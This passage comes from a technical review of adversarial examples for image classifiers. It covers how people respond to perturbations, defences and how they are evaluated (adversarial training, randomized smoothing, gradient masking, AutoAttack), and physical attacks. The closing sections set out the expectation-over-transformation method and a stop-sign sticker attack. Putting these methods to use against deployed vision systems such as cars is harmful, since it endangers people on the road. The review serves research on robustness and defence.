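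The experiment shows that a perturbation designed using only networks can shift people's answers in the intended direction, but not that people would misread the pictures in ordinary life. The changes were large enough to notice, the shift was measured after very short glimpses, and people with unlimited time generally still named the right animal.

### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, or another category. In their strictest design, with 389 participants, both versions could show an omelette, for example, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The expected answer changed with the category in the question, so people could not succeed by always picking the sharper or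 the more distorted version.

Over the four budgets, people picked the version that the attack favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. Even at a budget of 2/255, they picked it on 52% of trials. A network that was not part of the surrogate picked it on 85.3%, so people exceeded chance by about one-eighteenth as much as the network did.

Two simpler designs gave similar results, with a bias of 3 to 5 points in one and 5 to 7 in the other, but each has a weakness that the strict design avoids. In the first, people chose between a cat picture made more cat-like and one made less so, and may have responded to sharpness. The second compared each perturbation with its mirror image, and people may have judged by visible distortion, although a separate check suggested otherwise. In another comparison, people favoured perturbations made using transformer-style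 networks over those made using convolutional ones. The transformer perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, which suggests people respond to slight changes in outline.

This sensitivity falls far short of misclassification. People in these experiments only had to pick the more cat-like of two omelettes, which didn't require believing that either was a cat. When they had to name single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. In a cat and dog task at 32/255 with no time limit, they got 13.5% wrong with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of that difference may arise because the perturbation covers parts of the animal.

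### Guessing the machine's answer

People might be able to see what a network responds to but have no reason to mention it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In seven, participants heard about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then guessed its answers. In the other, they said what they saw.

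Five of the experiments used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network classifies as a familiar object such as a bagel. These images have no correct label, so they don't meet the strict definition of an adversarial example. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface texture.

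In every experiment, at least 81% of people matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the agreement was weaker than this figure suggests. With 48 labels to choose from, a person who matched the machine on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By that measure, people choosing at random would have shown about 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which a person and the machine gave the same answer. The last column below corrects those averages for chance with the formula used for κ.

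| What people judged | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| Patterns: "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
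| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 0.19 |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 0.06 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 0.19 |

Most people picked the machine's label a little more often than they would have by guessing, but hardly anyone did much better than guessing when there were many options. Of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels, none picked the machine's label for as many as half of the images.

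Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out where the remaining agreement came from. People chose from four labels for each of ten images that a network had labelled, such as a fluorescent orange curve it called "volcano". When the three other labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the other labels also suited the image ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve), the figure fell to 28.5%. This was a hard test, because the researchers picked the competing labels by eye. Still, the network had over 99% confidence in its label when choosing from all 1,000 labels.

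They also made new static images that two networks classified confidently, and people did no better than chance on any of them. Selecting images on which ten different networks agreed did not help. On those images, two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person choosing among competing labels agreed with a network only about 10% of the time.

Dujmović and colleagues make the stronger case. People can use colour and rough shape to rule out unsuitable labels, but they seldom see the object that the network reports. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, and suggest that this is due to the limits of eyes and screens. That cannot be the whole reason, since networks also fail after changes of colour or pose that anyone can see. Zhou and Firestone's more lasting point is that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing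 it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label and has no way to express that distinction.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A person who reads an altered picture correctly may also notice the alteration and expose the attack. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each one had been tampered with. Every photograph appeared in its original form and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255.

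Four out of five pictures were altered, so anyone who answered "altered" every time would have scored well, but the failures at 1/255 suggest that few people did so. Participants had also seen examples and knew what to look for, so ordinary viewers would probably notice less. Redgrave and Czajka measured only whether people noticed a change, not whether they misread the bird. On the same collection of photographs, the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at 1/255. An attacker who can feed pixels directly to an undefended model therefore doesn't need to make a change that people would notice.

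Larger changes can also leave people's answers intact. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric masks over photographs from ten easily distinguished categories. Six people, with no time limit, stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity. At the highest opacity, about 50%, even the best of the five models tested misclassified about 13% of the images. An ordinary 50-layer network performed poorly even at the lowest opacity, while a copy trained on masked images came close to the human scores. With six people and 25 images at each opacity, the study cannot precisely measure the gap between people and the best models, but the gap between people and the ordinary network is too wide for the small sample to matter. The masks were the same for every model and were not calculated from any model's gradients.

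A network can also correctly label images that people struggle to recognise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed small photographs as heavily as possible while keeping a network's answer correct. The network still gave the right label with almost full confidence when the objects had become coloured noise. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures. Five people in a pilot also did much worse than the attacked network, though five is far too few for a reliable estimate. A correct label therefore doesn't prove that the network used anything a person would recognise.

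### Are robust models more like people?

Adversarial training makes a network resist small perturbations by training it on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked whether networks trained this way are also better surrogates for people. They altered photographs of animals, showed each one to people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. The largest change they allowed was an ℓ2 distance of 30, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, that is about 20/255 per value.

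Perturbations designed on an adversarially trained network changed the category people reported for about 90% of the pictures, while those designed on an ordinary network hardly affected people. When the researchers aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit on perturbation size, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain it. Perturbations had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second adversarially trained network.

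These effects are much larger than in any earlier experiment, but the people were probably not wrong. If nine out of ten viewers no longer see a dog, the correct label has arguably changed, and the picture is no longer an adversarial example. The experiment undermines the assumption that limiting the size of a perturbation preserves the correct label. People also misread about 10% of the attacked images in one standard benchmark. The experiment further shows that the gradients of an adversarially trained network point towards changes that are meaningful to people, which is mostly not true of an ordinary network.

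Two observers can respond to some of the same changes and still draw the line between categories in different places, although many researchers have concluded from results like this that robust models see more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images on which robust models disagree. They used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier confidently labelled the image, for example, "lion" and the other "garbage truck". Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of labels, so six pairs of classifiers and three images for each combination produced 1,008 images.

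Sixty people judged 168 images each, with no time limit, so that ten people saw every image. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. On the images aimed at it, each classifier matched people's answers about half the time: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority answer of the other nine viewers matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Unclear images do not explain the classifiers' low scores, because they matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on images where all ten agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% on answers that people marked as certain. On a score that also took account of confidence, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly and the transformers showed no reliable match.

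The design forced the four scores to average 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image and any label a person chose matched exactly one of them. But the scores did not have to be so nearly equal. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four scores from real people stood out in this way.

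The images aimed at other classifiers give a fairer estimate of how human-like a robust model usually is. On these images, the four robust models scored 64.6% to 72.0%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. On average, one of these models agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the models' agreement above chance was a little over half that of people. Among the 17, models with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often.

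This is strong evidence against treating a robust model as a stand-in for a human viewer. It is weaker evidence against the claim that robust models are more human-like than ordinary ones, because the study included no ordinary models for comparison. In earlier work on small images, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people's answers tended to match the robust model's when it and an ordinary model gave different answers. The generated images also lie outside the small neighbourhoods of real photographs in which adversarial training controls a model's answers, so the disagreements with human viewers do not count as failures of robustness. Individual people may have similar undiscovered oddities, since nobody can yet search for images that exploit one person's vision.

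### A weak effect or a negligible one

Veerabadran and colleagues take the small biases as a sign that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle regularities in natural images. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the effect in brief viewing is real but stress that it is small. Human accuracy fell by less than 10% on pictures that networks misclassified with high confidence.

There is good evidence that people are weakly susceptible to adversarial perturbations. The perturbations pushed people towards the label that the attacker chose, both in brief glimpses and with unlimited time, which blurring or covering up a picture would not do. For most deployed systems, however, the effect on people is too small to matter. When perturbations are large enough to leave an undefended network with almost no correct answers, people with unlimited time still nearly always read the picture correctly.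 Human review is therefore a safeguard against these attacks, provided that the picture reaches a reviewer, which may not happen if the network is confident in its wrong answer. None of these experiments tested experts at their own work, such as radiologists reading scans.

Small biases could matter more when the target is the public rather than a classifier. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that an effect too weak to notice in one person can be reliable across a large population. For instance, an attacker might try to make a politician's photograph look slightly less trustworthy to millions of viewers. The researchers tested only categories such as cats and bottles, so it is not known whether a perturbation can shift an impression like trustworthiness.

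It is also unclear how much of people's resistance comes from robust vision and how much from weak attacks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* offers two explanations for why people with unlimited time resist. The brain's feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody can design using such networks. Gaziv and colleagues got much larger effects with a better surrogate, which somewhat supports the second explanation, although their perturbation budget was also larger. People's measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on their robustness, as it is for networks, and researchers have tried far fewer attacks on people.

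## Defences on the standard image benchmarks

Most research on protecting image classifiers uses the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photograph collections, usually with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 respectively. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly and none under attack. The best defended network classifies 73.71% correctly under attack, and nearly all of that gain comes from adversarial training. Researchers have reported high scores for many other defences without offering a proof, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that all of these defences were eventually broken.

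### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the network's average loss L small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made each picture as damaging as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the defender seeks the outer minimum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The training step described below uses the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) applied to their larger datasets in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

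1. Take a batch of 2,048 pictures with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each picture. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255, and no value may end up more than 8/255 from the original.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, still using the correct labels.
4. Hold the altered pictures fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.

Suppose the network gives an unaltered cat picture a 90% probability of being a cat, a loss of 0.11. Ordinary training would barely change the weights. If the attack cuts the probability to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61, and training on the altered picture changes the weights much more. The network therefore learns to rely less on faint textures that an attacker can reverse within the budget, even if they help on ordinary pictures.

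For step 3, Bartoldson and colleagues use a variant called TRADES. It adds the loss on the original picture to five times a measure of how much the attack changes the network's answer. A larger multiplier favours robustness over accuracy on original pictures.

Because of the ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Even so, researchers have improved their scores mainly by using larger networks and more data, including millions of synthetic pictures. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scores 44.04% on the leaderboard. The best later scores are about 66% for 2020, about 71% for 2023 and 73.71% for 2024.

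In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures from the web. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then finished briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the pictures cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. The large network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record.

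### Guarantees from random noise

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail under a new one. Randomized smoothing rules this out for small enough changes to the image. The defender trains the network on noisy images. To classify a new image, the defender makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, and uses the network's most common answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Let the noise have standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the leading answer to a noisy copy, and p_B an upper bound for the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

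R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The runner-up cannot have a probability above 1 − p_A, so a defender who knows only p_A can use the simpler R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof works because moving the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. The leading answer's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half while r is less than R.

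For example, if σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 930 of 1,000 noisy copies as "dog", the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

This guarantee holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, but the radius is small. A radius of 0.32, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, allows each value to change by about 1.5/255. The benchmark budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. More noise would widen the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. More copies help only up to a point. Even if all 1,000 copies had been classified as "dog", the radius would have been only 0.62.

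Other methods calculate a guarantee from the network's weights. One such CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the best attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Software for checking such proofs can also be faulty. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites a study that found bugs in three established programs.

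### Purification and detection

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image. A common method adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. Two such defences had reported robust accuracies of 71.29% and 70.47% on CIFAR-10. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that this robustness collapses under a correct test. Earlier evaluations had miscalculated the gradients through the denoising steps and tried too few of the possible random outcomes. The defence still failed when it took a majority vote over several purified copies.

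Some defences add a detector that rejects pictures that look altered. An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the search for a picture that fools both the detector and the classifier. False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. If one picture in 100,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every attack.

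### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Most of the broken defences had made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find without removing them. PGD relies on the gradient, so it fails when the gradient does not lead towards nearby adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A defence might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does any value very close to it, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a value of 108 becomes 112, so rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 16. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient can find such changes easily.

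*REGroup* (2020) distinguishes three forms of gradient masking: the gradients become too small, the defence removes them, or randomness makes them unreliable. Defenders often cause masking by accident. Talluri cites work showing that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients (*MUTEN*, 2021), and the researchers broke all seven at least in part. When a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, they ran the step as normal but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

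Their work strengthened the case for adaptive attacks, since an attacker must study a defence to know which component to work around. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can now usually break a defence by applying known ideas thoroughly.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time, and each one is different, so they make it hard to compare hundreds of models. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. It counts a picture as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four of the attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

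- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, used to raise the ordinary loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss based on differences between raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss, so a defence cannot mask its gradient that way.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
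- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, in all but one case they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than 10 points.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboard. It also invites adaptive attacks, partly to discourage defenders from designing only for AutoAttack. It publishes the lowest robust accuracy found for each model. Its rules exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each picture, because a fixed set of attacks cannot test them reliably.

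### The dispute over a multi-resolution ensemble

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to work without adversarial training. Their network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise added. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. The reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When an attacker changed a blank picture until the network called it a cat, cat-like features appeared in the picture, as researchers had previously seen with robust networks.

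That November, Zhang and three colleagues reported an adaptive attack that cut the robust accuracy to nearly zero. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that their code let the attack exceed its limit of 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the code measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort measured changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, thanked Fort, and published a corrected version with a second team that had tested the defence independently.

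The corrected attacks still broke most of the defence. The table shows how robust accuracy on 100 test images fell as Zhang and colleagues added each technique.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Designed on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
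| Also more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the techniques that Zhang and colleagues added after AutoAttack, removing CrossMax while designing the attack reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 the most, so CrossMax had been masking the gradients. A simple check would have exposed this weakness earlier. It retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then tests whether the original attack can find one. The attack succeeded in only 60% of these tests.

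Fort replied that Zhang and colleagues had tested a weak demonstration version. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, against correctly bounded attacks, for a stronger model that used all 54 layers of its underlying network. He also argued that some successful attacks should not count as errors. At a lecture, he showed an altered image of a house that the network classified as a road and an altered image of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Most of the audience, given a short list of options, chose the same wrong labels as the network.

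Fort was right about the bug, and a stronger version of the defence may well be more robust than the one Zhang and colleagues tested. But a score a little above 20% is less than half of the 48% first reported. Two pictures and a short list of labels are too little evidence to tell how many of the successful attacks would fool people. The dispute is good evidence that AutoAttack alone is not enough to test a defence with random parts, and that attacks need checking too. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial examples and test them with a separate program.

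### Where the results stand

Some of the models on the leaderboard also lost much of their robustness when researchers designed attacks specifically for them. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes the gradient erratic. A stable neural ODE is a network designed so that slightly different inputs settle towards the same internal state. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the features of a network that has already had adversarial training.

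| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, but uses only the AutoAttack scores. The adaptive attack lowers MeanSparse to 73.10%, slightly below the network of Bartoldson and colleagues on which it is built, so the added step may contribute only masking. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench likewise shows MeanSparse falling from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of the network it modifies. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson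 and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher score of 76.63% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 86.81%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network's units behave like coupled oscillators that pull their neighbours into step. Because the oscillators start in random states, the researchers used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws.

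This result is probably not a new record. Perturbations designed on an ordinary 50-layer network cut the new model's accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one using a surrogate, so the main test must have missed many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. They point out that Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was less effective than the gradient-based attacks, which is evidence against complete gradient masking. The defence is also very sensitive to its settings. Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%.

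### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a new model only with earlier robust models. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with the best ordinary models. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
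|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy the defence itself removes, because the best ordinary models often use stronger designs. It is still approximate because Bunzel found an exact match for only about half of the models. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points. Newer models also lose less than average. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

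Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. An operator might have to choose between an ordinary CIFAR-10 model that is right 99.5% of the time but always fails under attack, and the model of Bartoldson and colleagues. The robust model makes 5.8 more mistakes per hundred unaltered pictures and 73.7 fewer per hundred attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of all pictures are attacks. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.08%.

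### How far more computing power can go

Larger networks and more data have raised robust accuracy for years, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could continue. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generators of differing quality. The researchers then fitted formulas to the results. In the simplest case, with perfect synthetic pictures, the predicted loss for a network with N parameters and D training pictures is

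L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Lower-quality synthetic images raise both B and E, so adding more of them cannot make up for their lower quality.

With good synthetic pictures, extra computing power is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. For ten times the computation, the formula gives a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many pictures. By this standard, the previous best network was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation on more pictures, scored 71.59%, about 1 point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the network that reached 73.71%.

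The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is about what people score on these attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is roughly a billion times the computation they used for their best network, and it would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

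The formulas accurately predicted the loss for two generators left out of the fitting, which is good evidence that they hold within the range tested. The figure of 10³⁰ is much less certain, because it extrapolates a billionfold from one family of networks on one dataset and assumes that training methods stay the same. Still, it suggests that nobody will solve the benchmark just by applying more compute to current methods.

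### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

To find out why robust accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the altered versions and rated their confidence. The three people then classified the originals.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly, and GPT-4 got 44% right. If people got all of the other 7,371 pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

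The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four observers gave the correct label or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. This is lower than the average human error of 9.5% because one observer may misread a picture that another reads correctly. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most observers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object of the correct class.

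When the researchers removed the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. A perfect score on the original benchmark is therefore neither possible nor desirable, because a network would have to label some pictures as things they no longer show. But the invalid pictures account for little more than a quarter of the network's failures. People could still recognise the correct object in the other 1,902 pictures it got wrong, which make up almost one in five of the test set.

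The exact share of invalid pictures is uncertain. Three researchers who knew the purpose of the study are a small and unusual sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so the attack did not cause all their errors on the altered ones. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that the share depends on the network under attack as well as on the budget.

### What a fixed budget leaves out

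Some changes within a budget of 8/255 alter the correct answer, and many changes that leave it the same exceed the budget. For example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer, but it changes brightness values by the full 255 along an edge between black and white.

Resistance to one kind of change carries over only partly to others. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network against ℓ∞ attacks alone, yet it beat the previous best ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. But Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, as a real attacker can, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average scores had improved.

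RobustBench justifies its focus on norm budgets by noting that researchers have studied them most and that robust networks have other uses, such as interpreting what a network has learned. For a deployed system, a high score shows resistance to faint changes spread over the whole picture. A score at 8/255 doesn't measure how the network would respond to a sticker on a road sign, which can completely change a small part of the picture.

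## Road signs and depth cameras in cars

The benchmark attacks edit a picture file directly. Someone attacking a car from the roadside can only change physical objects, which the car's camera records from changing distances and angles and in changing light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) presented a way to make adversarial examples that survive such changes. They noted that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after even small changes, which had suggested that real systems might be safe.

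### Optimising over many views

The attacker builds the expected changes into the search. Athalye and colleagues called this expectation over transformation, and Athalye later used the same averaging against defences that rely on randomness. Let t be a change of view picked at random from the range that the attacker expects. The attack looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

the average over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

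Here P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label y*, d is the visible difference from the original object x in the same view, and λ is the weight on that difference. The search is projected gradient descent, except that each step renders the altered object in a batch of random views and averages the gradient over them. The views differ in distance, angle, lighting, camera noise and printing errors.

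Suppose a classifier scores "stop" 3 points above the attacker's label in each of three views of a sign. One perturbation cuts this lead by 8 points from straight ahead but by only 1 point in the other two views. Another cuts it by 4 points in all three. An attack designed using only the head-on view would choose the first perturbation, which fools the classifier in that view alone. An attack that maximises the average cut across the three views would choose the second, which fools the classifier in all of them.

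Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle that Inception v3 labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and gave another wrong label in 16. The network labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 31. It always recognised unaltered prints of both objects, and the altered ones still look like a turtle and a baseball to a person.

A perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. Physical attacks are therefore often visible, and the attacker relies on people mistaking the change for something harmless.

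### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, brought the idea to road signs. They had to deal with some further limits. An attacker cannot alter the scenery behind a sign, a camera may not register very faint marks, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Their method minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + printing penalty + the average over views i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*).

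The mask M equals 1 where a sticker will go and 0 everywhere else. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in view i, and J is the loss for the attacker's label. The printing penalty grows as the colours get further from those a printer can produce. The views included real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects.

The researchers chose where to put the stickers by first running the search over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then placed the mask over those places and shaped it to look like graffiti.

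The researchers tested the signs on two classifiers of their own, one trained on US signs and one mostly on German signs. The stationary tests used 15 positions up to 40 feet from the sign. In the driving tests, a phone camera on a car filmed the approach from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Attacker's label | Success, stationary | Success, driving |
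|---|---|---|---|---|
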